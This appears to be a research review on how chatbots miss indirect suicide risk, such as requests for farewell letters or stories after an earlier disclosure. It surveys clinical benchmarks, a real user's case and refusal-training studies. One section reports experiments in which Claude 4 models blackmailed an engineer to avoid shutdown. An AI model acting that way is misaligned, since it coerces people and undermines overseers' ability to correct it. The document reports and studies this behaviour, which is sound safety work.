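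Mixed replies are weak evidence that models detect the risk. Something in the conversation must have prompted the referral, but the word "suicide" in a request for a story could do so even if the model hadn't connected the story to the user. A professional novelist could get the same crisis-line details. A reply that mentioned the user's own earlier statements and then supplied the story anyway would be much stronger evidence.

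The cause matters because better detection would do little for a model that already detects the danger. Researchers could test for the cause by giving a model the same disclosure with and without a writing task. If it asked about the user's safety only when there was no task, the task would be the likely cause. If it ignored the disclosure both times, the problem would be detection.

Transluce applies the observation to "many" of the remaining behaviors, but not all. A model can also respond badly when the user hasn't asked it to write anything, for instance by agreeing with everything they say about how hopeless their life is.

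### Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT

ChatGPT helped a real user, Sophie Rottenberg, with a farewell note. Her mother, Laura Reiley, gave NPR the nearly 1,800-page record of Sophie's conversations with the chatbot.

Rottenberg mostly used the chatbot as a personal assistant. It found recipes, edited her resume and cover letters, and suggested names for a puppy. She also had it act as a therapist called Harry and repeatedly asked it for help with her health and mood. Her parents knew she was often on her phone in the mornings, but it didn't occur to them that she was spending hours talking to a chatbot.

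At one point Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts. It praised her for sharing this and gave her a six-step plan that included seeking professional support and contacting 988. Reiley says her daughter was unable to act on much of the advice and thinks it was easy to ignore, probably because so much of it came as bullet points. NPR could not establish whether Rottenberg ever contacted 988.

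ChatGPT recommended help and at first refused to write a suicide note for her, but it later wrote the one she left for her parents. Axios describes a similar mixed reply, but with the referral and the material in a single response.

Commenting on a real conversation, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside said that ChatGPT was responding to Rottenberg's request, which is very close to Transluce's observation about tasks. She said that if she knew a person was suicidal, she would talk about the suicidal thoughts first, asking, for example, what they had been like that day and what had happened just before the thoughts began.

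Whiteside also noticed that Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist about these thoughts, and that ChatGPT didn't explore why. Asking might have revealed how ashamed she was. Whiteside thinks ChatGPT missed an opportunity to then tell Rottenberg that many people have felt the same way and found someone they could trust.

The case is a less certain example of an indirect request. NPR doesn't quote Rottenberg's words, but the earlier refusal suggests that the chatbot had treated the request as dangerous. She had also disclosed her suicidal thoughts openly, so the note is hard to explain as a missed hint. More likely, a safeguard worked at one point and failed at another, which better detection of hidden distress would not have fixed.

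The case also doesn't show how today's models behave, because Rottenberg was using a version of ChatGPT well over a year older than the newest variants in Transluce's tests. OpenAI told NPR that it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in difficult moments, and Transluce's results suggest that newer models rarely help with such notes.

The fiction that Schwettmann's friend shared is more recent evidence from outside a simulation. Together, the two cases show that real people have received both kinds of help. They can't show how often this happens, because the conversations became known only when Schwettmann's friend chose to share the fiction and Rottenberg's best friend found the record on her laptop.

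Rottenberg's parents received a note that a chatbot had written, and Reiley said it did not sound like her daughter. Transluce's tests measure how a chatbot might affect a user in crisis, but a farewell note also affects the people who receive it.

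## How models miss risk that is not stated in the request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a household budget and remarks that their family would be better off without them. Fifteen messages later, with the budget done, they ask for help writing a warm letter to their children. To respond well, the model has to notice the remark, keep track of it while discussing rent and groceries, connect it with the letter, and reply differently than it would to a parent who hadn't made that remark.

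If any one of these steps fails, the user gets the letter but no response to the risk. A model that is fairly reliable at each step could still fail often. For example, if it completed each step 90% of the time (an invented figure), and success at one step didn't affect the others, it would complete all four only about 66% of the time.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most evaluations have focused on emergencies, so there is less evidence about conversations like this one. The relevant studies use very different methods, and each tests only part of the sequence.

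### Where each step can fail

A hint of suicide risk is easy to miss because it resembles things people say on a bad day. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers and found that chatbots did worst when a disclosure was ambiguous or suggested moderate risk, and that they often failed to recognize implicit risk. They were generally good at empathy and validation, which can hide the problem because a kind reply can seem good even if it treats danger as ordinary sadness.

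A model can also notice distress but misjudge how serious it is. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared older chatbots' ratings of veterans' risk with those of mental health professionals. The chatbots rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high.

The remark may have less effect on the replies as the conversation moves on to groceries. A user who regrets saying too much might also take it back by explaining that they were only tired, and a model that accepts the explanation has no obvious reason to return to the subject.

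Connecting the remark with the letter is a separate task, and models can do something similar under easier conditions. In one experiment that Elbarbary and colleagues describe, ChatGPT running GPT-4 recognized how a history of depression and access to lethal means interact, while the GPT-3.5 version did not. But the researchers gave the models short written cases and asked them to assess suicide risk. In the budget conversation, the two important statements are far apart and the user has asked only for a letter.

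Finally, the model has to act on the risk it has recognized. Lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that Claude was better at judging replies to suicidal statements than people who had recently completed training in suicide intervention. ChatGPT scored close to master's-level counselors, and Gemini about as well as school staff before such training. But choosing a good reply on a test is much easier than producing one when the user wants something else. Kelly and colleagues found that chatbots did not ask about risk unprompted and often took several turns to refer the user to a crisis service or a professional.

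Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested OLMo 2, an openly available language model, in conversations of several turns. As users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. A person in crisis might well experience this withdrawal as rejection. Judd and colleagues' 2025 preprint also reports that the model often failed to acknowledge the risk factors users had expressed. However, its replies varied with the signs of risk, so the problem was not simply a failure to notice them.

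### Tests that ask one question at a time

Some large tests use standalone questions instead of conversations. Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues wrote 30 questions related to suicide, covering statistics and policy, suicide attempts, and advice for someone with suicidal thoughts. Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly, and the researchers sorted the questions by average rating into five levels, from very low to very high risk. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, which produced 9,000 responses, and recorded whether each response gave specific information or deflected.

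Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones, while Gemini did so only 25% of the time. The problem was between these extremes, where ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%.

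According to Elbarbary and colleagues, the odds that chatbots would directly answer low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ significantly from the odds for very-low-risk ones. The chatbots distinguished the most dangerous questions from harmless ones, but did not reliably do so for moderately dangerous questions.

Those chatbots date from late 2024. In March 2026 the researchers repeated the test with newer versions and added Grok and Llama (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*). They asked each of the five chatbots the same 30 questions, each 100 times in the consumer app and 100 times through the API, for 30,000 responses in total. The apps directly answered 4.6% of the very-high-risk questions and 48.4% of the high-risk ones. Through the API, the rates were 24.8%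 and 80.1%.

Newer models therefore didn't solve the problem with intermediate risk. The results also suggest that much of the apps' caution comes from safeguards that companies add around the model. Transluce, however, found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their resource banners. The findings probably differ because Cantor and colleagues mostly asked questions that stated their subject plainly, which an added safeguard can recognize. A request for a letter to one's children is much harder for a safeguard to recognize as a sign of risk. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models and measures.

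Other results fit the idea that some safeguards respond to the topic more than to the person's situation. When the question asked for supportive advice, a direct answer was usually right, but the apps gave one only 72.4% of the time, compared with 91.2% through the API. Petrova notes that in the original test, too, a chatbot might have refused because of a keyword without understanding the context. A safeguard that reacts to keywords would turn away some people who openly asked for support and miss someone at risk whose request contained no alarming words.

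A direct answer is only a rough sign of danger, because the researchers did not grade how harmful each answer was. Also, 67.5% of the direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions mentioned crisis resources or mental health professionals.

Repeating each question 100 times makes these rates precise for the questions asked, but only five questions were high-risk, and another five might have given quite different results. The repetition still makes the test good for comparing chatbots, since each receives exactly the same words.

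For indirect requests, the more serious limitation is that every question began a new conversation. The researchers also switched off memory features where they could, so that one run would not affect another. The chatbots therefore had no earlier disclosure to connect with a request. A model could give the ideal response to all 30 questions and still write the letter after the budget conversation without checking for risk.

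### Role-plays that clinicians scored

Mpathic's benchmark, released in May 2026, comes closer to that situation. Axios reports that fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role-plays about suicide risk, each 10 to 15 turns long. The risk was explicit in some and subtle in others. Clinicians, not automated judges, scored the replies of six models and could mark both helpful and harmful behavior in the same reply.

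According to Mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), the scoring covers detection, interpretation and response quality, and gives more weight to higher-risk scenarios. Separating these failures is more useful than a single pass or fail because a model that overlooks a hint needs a different fix from one that recognizes the hint but responds poorly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on suicide risk. GeekWire reports that GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies, but that the evaluators found it wasn't always proactive enough. A model can avoid saying anything dangerous to a person in crisis and still fail to ask whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the signs of risk were obvious but was weaker on subtle early ones.

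Mpathic's statements differ somewhat on whether models are weaker at detecting risk or at responding to it. Its announcement says that the models often recognized distress even when the user did not state the risk directly, but were less consistent in responding as a clinician would expect. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder of the company, told Axios that almost all the models struggled with more nuanced signals. Schlosser also said that the quality of advice tends to decline over a long conversation. The announcement ranks the models without giving their scores, so readers can't tell from it how much of the problem lies in detection.

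Schwettmann's remark to Axios about poor detection is closer to Schlosser's view. Both accounts may be right, because a model could recognize fairly reliably that someone is sad and still miss that the sadness changes the meaning of a later request.

The models did worse in Mpathic's separate benchmark on eating disorders, where people often present the risk as dieting, discipline or fitness. In one role-play, the user casually mentioned a clear sign of disordered eating, and the model complimented them on it and asked a friendly follow-up question. Indirect requests about suicide are very similar, because the user's words sound ordinary or even healthy. This suggests that models have a general difficulty recognizing risk that people express in everyday terms.

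Grin Lord, Mpathic's chief executive, says people show risk through subtle behavior that is "obvious to human clinicians." This seems to overstate how well clinicians spot risk, given how often health services fail to detect acute risk in people who later die by suicide. A possible weakness of the test is that clinicians wrote the hints for other clinicians to recognize, so they may be clearer than hints from someone who is trying to hide their thoughts.

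A role-play of 10 to 15 turns can include an early hint and a later request, which a single question cannot, but it is still short compared with the conversations some people have. Mpathic's announced results don't separate requests for letters or stories from other subtle signs of risk. They therefore support the general claim that models miss indirect risk, but don't show how often a model would write a farewell letter.

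Mpathic works for several leading AI developers whose models it may have tested, and it says it applies the same standards to all of them. It has a commercial reason to report that its clients' models are good, but because it also sells help with this problem, it has a reason to report that plenty of work remains. Publishing the scores for each model and type of scenario would make it easier to judge whether either interest affected the results.

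### Very long conversations with real users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One of the users died by suicide.

Each person averaged more than 20,000 messages across about 250 conversations, far more than in any of the simulated tests. The median conversation had only 14 messages, so length was often not the main difficulty. A person could easily disclose a risk in one conversation and make a request in a later one, where the model might not see the disclosure.

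The researchers had a language model label each message for 28 behaviors and themes, using the three previous messages as context. Two researchers then checked all 81 messages it had labeled as expressing suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases.

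These messages stated the user's thoughts openly, but in more than 40% of cases the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor pointed to outside help. The same chatbots would probably not have done better when users only hinted at such thoughts. However, about 81% of the chats used GPT-4o, an older model, and 11.8% used GPT-5. Seven harmful replies are also too few to estimate a precise rate, especially since several may have gone to the same person.

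The 69 confirmed messages are about one in 5,700, so even an open disclosure can be a tiny part of what a user has written. The real number was probably higher, because the researchers checked only messages that met a strict threshold for the label, and they note that people may use euphemisms.

The method would also miss most indirect requests. The labeling model had only three earlier messages for context, so it could not have connected the letter in the budget example to a remark made fifteen messages before. The study therefore can't show how often these users asked for something that was dangerous only because of an earlier disclosure. Researchers could look for such cases by reading everything a user asked for after each confirmed disclosure.

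Even people who had time to study the logs found some of the messages hard to interpret. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the labeling model distinguish role-play from what users really meant. One user started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A model that treats all fiction as harmless would have been wrong about that conversation, and it could be wrong about a story about the user's own death.

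The 19 users came forward or were already in the news because of the harm, so their logs are not a random sample and the percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general. All of the logs also contained signs of delusional thinking, which many people with suicidal thoughts do not have. The logs are much better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. They show that safeguards sometimes failed with real people who said plainly that they were suicidal, and that real use can go on far longer than most tests allow.

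### Why an earlier disclosure matters more than the wording

A better detector of suspicious requests would not be enough to fix some of these failures. A worked example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask for a farewell letter and 10 of them are at risk of suicide. The others are retiring, emigrating or leaving a job. If a detector that reads only the request catches 80% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags eight people who are at risk and about 50 who are not, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct.

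If the detector screens only people who disclosed suicidal thoughts earlier in the conversation, and half of them are at risk, it correctly flags 400 out of 1,000 and wrongly flags 25. About 94% of its flags are then correct, although the detector and the wording of the requests have not changed. The table also includes a case in between, in which a vaguer hint raises the share at risk to 10%.

| What the user said earlier | At risk, per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
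|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| A vague hint | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| A disclosure | 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

The calculation is simpler with odds. The detector flags people at risk 16 times as often as other people, because 80% is 16 times 5%. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that someone is at risk by 16:

odds after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (0.80 / 0.05)

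For someone who has said nothing relevant, the probability rises from 1% to 14% (odds of 1:99 to 16:99). For someone who has made a disclosure, it rises from 50% to 94% (odds of 1:1 to 16:1).

Detecting risk more accurately from a request's wording helps much less than using what the user said earlier. If the detector caught 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the others, it would make half as many false alarms, but without any earlier context only about 27% of its alarms would be correct.

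The example depends on how informative the disclosure is. To raise the share at risk from 1% to 50%, a disclosure must be 99 times as common among people at risk as among everyone else who asks for such a letter. That ratio is high but not absurd, because very few people writing to their colleagues about retirement also say that they want to die. A remark about being a burden is less distinctive, but it would need to be only 11 times as common among people at risk to raise the share to 10%, as in the middle row. The example also assumes that the detector works equally well in all three groups, which may not be true if people who disclose suicidal thoughts word their requests differently.

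Whether 14% is too low depends on what the chatbot does after an alarm. Refusing to help would turn away about six people with an innocent reason for every person at risk, while asking how the user is doing would take a retiree only a few seconds. Context doesn't remove the need to decide how to respond, since the detector misses 100 of the 500 people at risk even with a disclosure.

It also can't help with people who hide their suicidal thoughts completely. The chatbot can't tell them apart from the retirees and emigrants in the first row, and the letter may be the only sign they ever give.

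## Why training to refuse explicit requests does not carry over

Transluce measured how the chatbots behaved but did not examine their internals or training data, so its results can't show why a model that refuses a plea for help to die will still write a story about the user's death. The best explanations come from research on other failures of safety training and on how models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts. None of that research tested requests for farewell notes or fiction, so the explanations are plausible for those tasks but not established.

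### What refusal training rewards

In refusal training, a model gets a high score for declining a request that its developers have marked as harmful. The score doesn't include the reason for refusing, so many different rules would earn the same scores, and a model may learn a narrower one than its developers intended. Suppose the training examples cover the first three situations in the table below but not the fourth. The model could then score equally well with a narrow rule, which is to refuse when the request's own words ask for help with suicide, or a broad rule, which is to hold back whenever the help could contribute to the user's suicide.

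| Situation | In the training examples? | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks outright for help to die | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| A student asks how suicide rates have changed | Yes | Help | Help |
| A retiree wants a farewell letter to colleagues | Yes | Help | Help |
| A user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts wants a letter to their family | No | Help | Hold back |

Both rules get every training example right, so the scores don't favor the broad one. The narrow rule is probably also easier to learn, because everything that triggers it is in one sentence. To apply the broad rule, a model has to combine a request with a disclosure that may have come much earlier. Real models don't contain neat rules like these, and real training sets are far more varied, but the same problem arises whenever the examples leave out the cases where two rules would lead to different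 responses.

The harmless examples that developers add to prevent needless refusals could make the problem worse. An obvious example is a novelist's request for a scene about a character's suicide. Rewarding the model for writing that scene teaches it, correctly, that the subject alone is no reason to refuse. But someone in crisis may make a nearly identical request by asking for a story about a character much like themselves.

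Training for helpfulness has a similar effect. Imagine 10,000 training examples in which a user wants a letter, 10 of which follow a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. A model that always writes the letter does the right thing in 99.9% of them. If the raters penalize it for writing the letter in the other 10, it is still rewarded for doing so in 9,990. If the raters see only the final request, they will reward all 10,000.

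The disclosure has little effect even though the app normally sends the model the earlier conversation. One likely reason is that training on single messages gives the model no practice in using earlier messages to decide whether to refuse. If the harmful part is always in the latest message, a model can earn a perfect score by considering only that message.

A safeguard that checks messages one at a time has a similar weakness. Suppose it rates each message for danger from 0 to 10 and steps in at 7. A remark that the user's family would be better off without them gets a 4, and a request for a warm letter to the children gets a 1. Neither score reaches 7, and even their sum is only 5. The two messages together are much more worrying than that, but a system can learn this only from examples that contain both.

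At least one developer's safety training has looked somewhat like this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training exercises that Anthropic used in experiments with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The exercises covered diverse topics, but in most of them the user's message contained a harmful request or an attempt to get around the model's safeguards, with little or no other context. Current training may be more varied, and the description doesn't include the number of exercises that concerned suicide.

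### How narrowly safety training can generalize

Kutasov and colleagues mainly studied a very different failure. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that training had mostly failed to cover such situations, rather than accidentally rewarding the behavior. Nearly all of the models' training against harmful behavior had consisted of chats with a user, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own with tools such as email.

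The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant had a chance to misbehave and did not. Although these examples closely resembled the test scenarios, the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then produced new replies in which the assistant more often discussed the ethical reasons for its choice. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of such replies cut it to about 1%. The assistant did the right thing in both the weaker and the stronger sets, so the improvement seems to have come from the reasons.

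Training on near copies of the test did little to improve the models' behavior in a separate, broader set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training examples. A model can therefore almost never show one well-known failure and still misbehave a good deal in other situations. The same may be true of recent chatbots, which almost never endorse suicide, though Transluce's data can't show whether the companies achieved this by similar means.

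Another kind of training carried over much better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These were very different from the blackmail scenarios, since the user had to make the choice and the assistant had no tools. Training on them still matched the best result from the near copies with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audits.

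The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's detailed description of the values and behavior it intends its models to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, barely better than with no such training.

The comparison with suicide-related requests is limited because a model that blackmails someone is doing something nobody asked for, while a model that writes a farewell note is following the user's instructions. The model's tendency to complete tasks may make the second failure harder to train away. Still, adding more refusals of explicit requests probably wouldn't do much about indirect ones, since training on 10,000 refusals of almost the same temptation had so little effect in the experiments. Examples that explain why a disclosure changes the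 meaning of a letter seem more likely to help, but someone would have to test that.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes more generally in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgment, not an experimental result, but Lindsey can study the models from the inside and works at a company that would presumably prefer to report the opposite.

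Some evidence also suggests that targeted training can generalize well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to correct 10 problems, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also improved results in multi-turn audits and on a test that the agents had not trained against. These methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original.

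So narrow generalization is not inevitable. But Chen and colleagues chose failures for which researchers already had public tests, so the agents could try one method after another and see whether the score rose. Helping with indirect requests is a less well-defined failure, especially when the request is for fiction, because clinicians haven't established which fictional replies do harm. People would need to agree on which replies should score well before agents could work on this failure in the same way. The profiles and definitions Transluce released may make that possible for farewell notes.

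### An experiment on disclosures

The closest research to this problem is on disclosures of suicidal thoughts. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight models respond to such disclosures, and whether poor responses come from refusing to engage or from something else. Most of the models were small, such as Llama-3.1-8B and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B, and the largest with a stated size had 27 billion parameters. Two were commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

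The researchers used three datasets of posts that real people wrote on social media. The first contained 1,504 posts from a Reddit community where people support one another through suicidal thoughts. The second was a sample of 1,500 posts from a collection made for detecting self-harm, and the third contained 243 posts from X that annotators labeled as being about self-harm.

Each model replied to each post under four conditions. The researchers varied two things independently, which is known as a two-by-two design:

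- **Labels.** The model either did or did not receive information about the post's content. For Reddit posts, this was a list of themes that software had detected, such as loneliness, feeling like a burden or possible high suicide risk. For the other posts, it was a note that human annotators had identified self-harm.
- **Protocol.** The model either did or did not receive instructions for responding, which the researchers had developed with clinicians.

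The protocol distinguishes three levels of concern. At the crisis level, the model should express concern for the person's safety, acknowledge their distress, ask whether they are safe right now, give emergency and crisis-line contacts, and urge them to reach someone they trust. The reply should be short and contain no general advice. At the middle level, the model should respond to what the person shared and ask directly about suicidal thoughts. At the lowest level, it should help as usual and bring up suicide only if the post calls for it. When a model received the protocol without labels, it had to choose the level itself.

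Two automated judges scored the replies without knowing which model had written them or under which condition. One judge looked for refusals, counting explicit ones, replies that only sent the person elsewhere, and generic sympathy that ignored what the person had written. The other checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking signs of suicide risk or giving inaccurate information about resources. A reply with at least one fault counted as risky, so the risk rate measures how often replies had faults, not how much harm they might do.

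The next table averages the eight models' rates, counting each model equally.

| Condition | Reddit: risk | Reddit: refusal | Self-harm sample: risk | Self-harm sample: refusal | X: risk | X: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | 5% | 32% | 5% | 19% | 8% |
| Labels only | 51% | 3% | 33% | 3% | 21% | 6% |
| Protocol only | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Both | 3% | under 1% | 4% | under 1% | 3% | under 1% |

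The labels made models somewhat more willing to engage, but the replies were no safer on average. On the Reddit posts, risk rose significantly for four of the eight models and didn't fall significantly for any. Results were mixed on the other two datasets, where several models improved but Gemma-3-27B's risk rate on posts from X rose from 24% to 67%. It missed fewer signs of distress in those posts but gave far more inaccurate information, including irrelevant or unreliable resources.

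The protocol worked far better than the labels. On its own it significantly reduced risk in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and with the labels in all 24. It also reduced refusal in the models that had refused most. Phi-4-mini refused 21.5% of the Reddit posts with neither aid, 10.7% with the protocol alone and 0.7% with both.

### Inattention was a bigger problem than refusal

Refusal was rare in most of the models, so it can't explain most of the risk. The researchers grouped the 29 faults into five types, of which inattention was the most common overall. A reply counts as inattentive if it misses or fails to respond properly to signs of suicide risk, severe distress, abuse or danger to someone else. The table gives the rates for Reddit posts when the models received neither labels nor protocol.

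| Model | Any fault | Inattention | Inaccurate information | Any refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 63.9% | 57.8% | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 49.2% | 15.6% | 12.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 43.6% | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 46.4% | 6.4% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8% | 38.3% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 37.7% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 19.1% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
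| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8% | 8.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |

MedGemma almost never refused, yet more than half of its replies were inattentive. A refusal can also count as inattentive, but refusals can't account for all the inattentive replies. Even if all of Phi-4-mini's refusals were inattentive, at least 25% of its replies were inattentive but not refusals. Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exception, since it gave inaccurate information more often than it was inattentive.

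For most of these models, the typical bad reply to a suicidal person engaged with the post but ignored the danger. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it polishes a letter and ignores the hopelessness behind it. Training that focuses on whether to refuse does little to address the quality of the replies a model gives when it doesn't refuse.

Goel and colleagues confirmed that refusing less isn't enough to lower risk. They directly reduced refusal in two models without supplying the protocol. They used sets of posts that included every post the model had originally refused. Risk rose in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. Phi-4-mini's risk rate on Reddit posts went from 45% to 71%. The models also became less likely to name the risk of suicide or self-harm.

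The protocol's benefit didn't depend on the model refusing less. When the researchers partly restored Phi-4-mini's refusals while it was following the protocol, refusal on Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but risk rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%.

The fall in risk from 44% to 3% probably overstates how much the models improved, though. The protocol's instructions are to voice concern, acknowledge distress and offer accurate contacts, and the judge looks for faults that are nearly the opposite. Some of the improvement therefore comes from models following instructions that closely match the scoring. Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts whether the replies would have helped, and Goel and colleagues say that a lower score may not mean a better outcome.

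The poor result for labels may have a similar explanation. The labels came with instructions not to mention them explicitly. A cautious model might have responded by avoiding the subject of suicide, and the judge could then have marked this as inattention. Labels with a plain instruction to talk about the danger might have worked better.

The study also has limits that matter for indirect requests. Every test used a single post, with no conversation before it and no request after it. The writers described their distress, and none asked the model for a letter or a story. The researchers note that their data may not represent indirect expressions of distress or disclosures that develop over time. The largest current models might respond differently from the mostly small ones in the study.

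### The refusal direction

Goel and colleagues also examined the internal computations of six of the models to see what was associated with their refusals. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent features of the text and affect what the model writes next. Researchers can record activations if the model's parameters are public.

A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful instructions and its average activations on harmless ones:

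refusal direction = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless instructions

If a model had only two activations, and they averaged 5 and 2 on harmful instructions and 1 and 2 on harmless ones, the differences would be 4 and 0. Only the first activation distinguishes the two groups, so a new message with a high first activation would look more like the harmful instructions. Real models have thousands of activations at each stage of processing, but researchers can still calculate how far a message lies along the direction given by the differences and use the result as a score.

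The researchers calculated the direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing the harmful ones that mentioned suicide or self-harm. In all six models, the direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly. They then scored the social media posts along the same direction to see whether it predicted which ones a model had refused.

The score predicted explicit refusals in the two models that refused most often. If you picked one Reddit post that Llama-3.1-8B had explicitly refused and one that it had engaged with, the refused post would have the higher score about 93% of the time, compared with 90% for Phi-4-mini. With a score that had no predictive value, this would happen 50% of the time. The predictions were weaker on some of the other data, falling to 73% for Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals on X.

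The evidence from the other four models is limited because they refused so few posts. The direction predicted Gemma-3-27B's refusals well in the one dataset with enough of them to measure. For gpt-oss-20b, it predicted refusals on Reddit posts but was no better than chance on the self-harm sample, and the model refused only about 20 posts in each.

A direction calculated without any suicide-related examples still predicts which distressed people a model will turn away. Someone who writes that they want to die usually hasn't asked for anything harmful, but the post may share enough with a harmful request to trigger the same response. This suggests that refusal training can tie refusals to features that only roughly match the danger, though Goel and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that models interpret disclosures as harmful requests.

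A disclosure can sound alarming even when there is nothing to refuse. Indirect requests may cause the opposite error, because a request for a warm letter sounds harmless even when there is good reason for caution. If so, a letter request should score low on the refusal direction even when it follows a disclosure. Goel and colleagues didn't score any such requests, but other researchers could do so fairly easily with an open model and Transluce's transcripts.

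### Whether models notice the risk and help anyway

A competing explanation is that models recognize the danger but were never taught that these tasks are unsafe. The research Nix reported fits this view, since it found chatbots good at spotting distress but unreliable at referring people to help.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from models that received only the protocol. They had to judge the level of concern for themselves, and they did almost as well as models that also received the labels. The protocol didn't change the models' parameters, so they must already have been able to recognize most of these disclosures. Labels alone, which gave models information about the danger but no instructions for responding, didn't help on average.

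However, the protocol also told the models to assess the risk before replying. An improvement with the protocol could therefore mean either that a model had noticed the danger but didn't know how to respond, or that it could have noticed the danger but never checked. The difference may not matter much to someone designing a chatbot, because one instruction could fix both problems.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on posts from X were an exception. The protocol alone barely changed its risk rate, which went from 16.9% to 16.5%, and its rate of inattention nearly doubled. When the model also received the annotators' label, its risk rate fell to 2.1%. Without the label, the model may have failed to recognize the risk in many of these posts and placed them at the lowest level of concern, where the protocol told it not to bring up suicide.

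A small exploratory analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests how a model might detect a risk and still respond badly. They traced which internal concepts influenced 20 inattentive replies from three very small models. In the replies from one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, concepts related to suicide risk activated concepts related to crisis resources, but a separate pattern for writing a supportive letter shaped the reply. This is close to what the rival explanation predicts. But this finding rests on seven replies, the researchers had to use a related model for the tracing, and they describe the results as a map of associations, not proof of a cause.

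The case that chatbots are poor at recognizing distress is stronger when people only hint at it. Schwettmann's remark to Axios about poor detection and Mpathic's results both support this. The Reddit posts came from a community devoted to suicidal thoughts, so many were probably much plainer than a passing remark in a conversation about a household budget. A model that recognizes distress in those posts may well miss it in such a remark.

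Many newer models write out their reasoning before they reply. If that reasoning mentions the user's earlier disclosure and the model writes the note anyway, the model clearly didn't miss the disclosure. But a model could also notice the disclosure without mentioning it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and worries that people will be less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Examining activations could help, because they might contain a signal of suicide risk even when the model never mentions it.

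Researchers could also test the explanations directly by applying the two-by-two design to indirect requests. They could give a model a conversation that contains a disclosure and then a request for a letter. They would point out the disclosure in one condition, explain how to handle such requests in another, and do both in a third. If pointing out the disclosure were enough to change the reply, the main problem would be poor recognition. If the reply changed only when researchers explained how to handle the request, the problem would be that the model lacked guidance on what to do.

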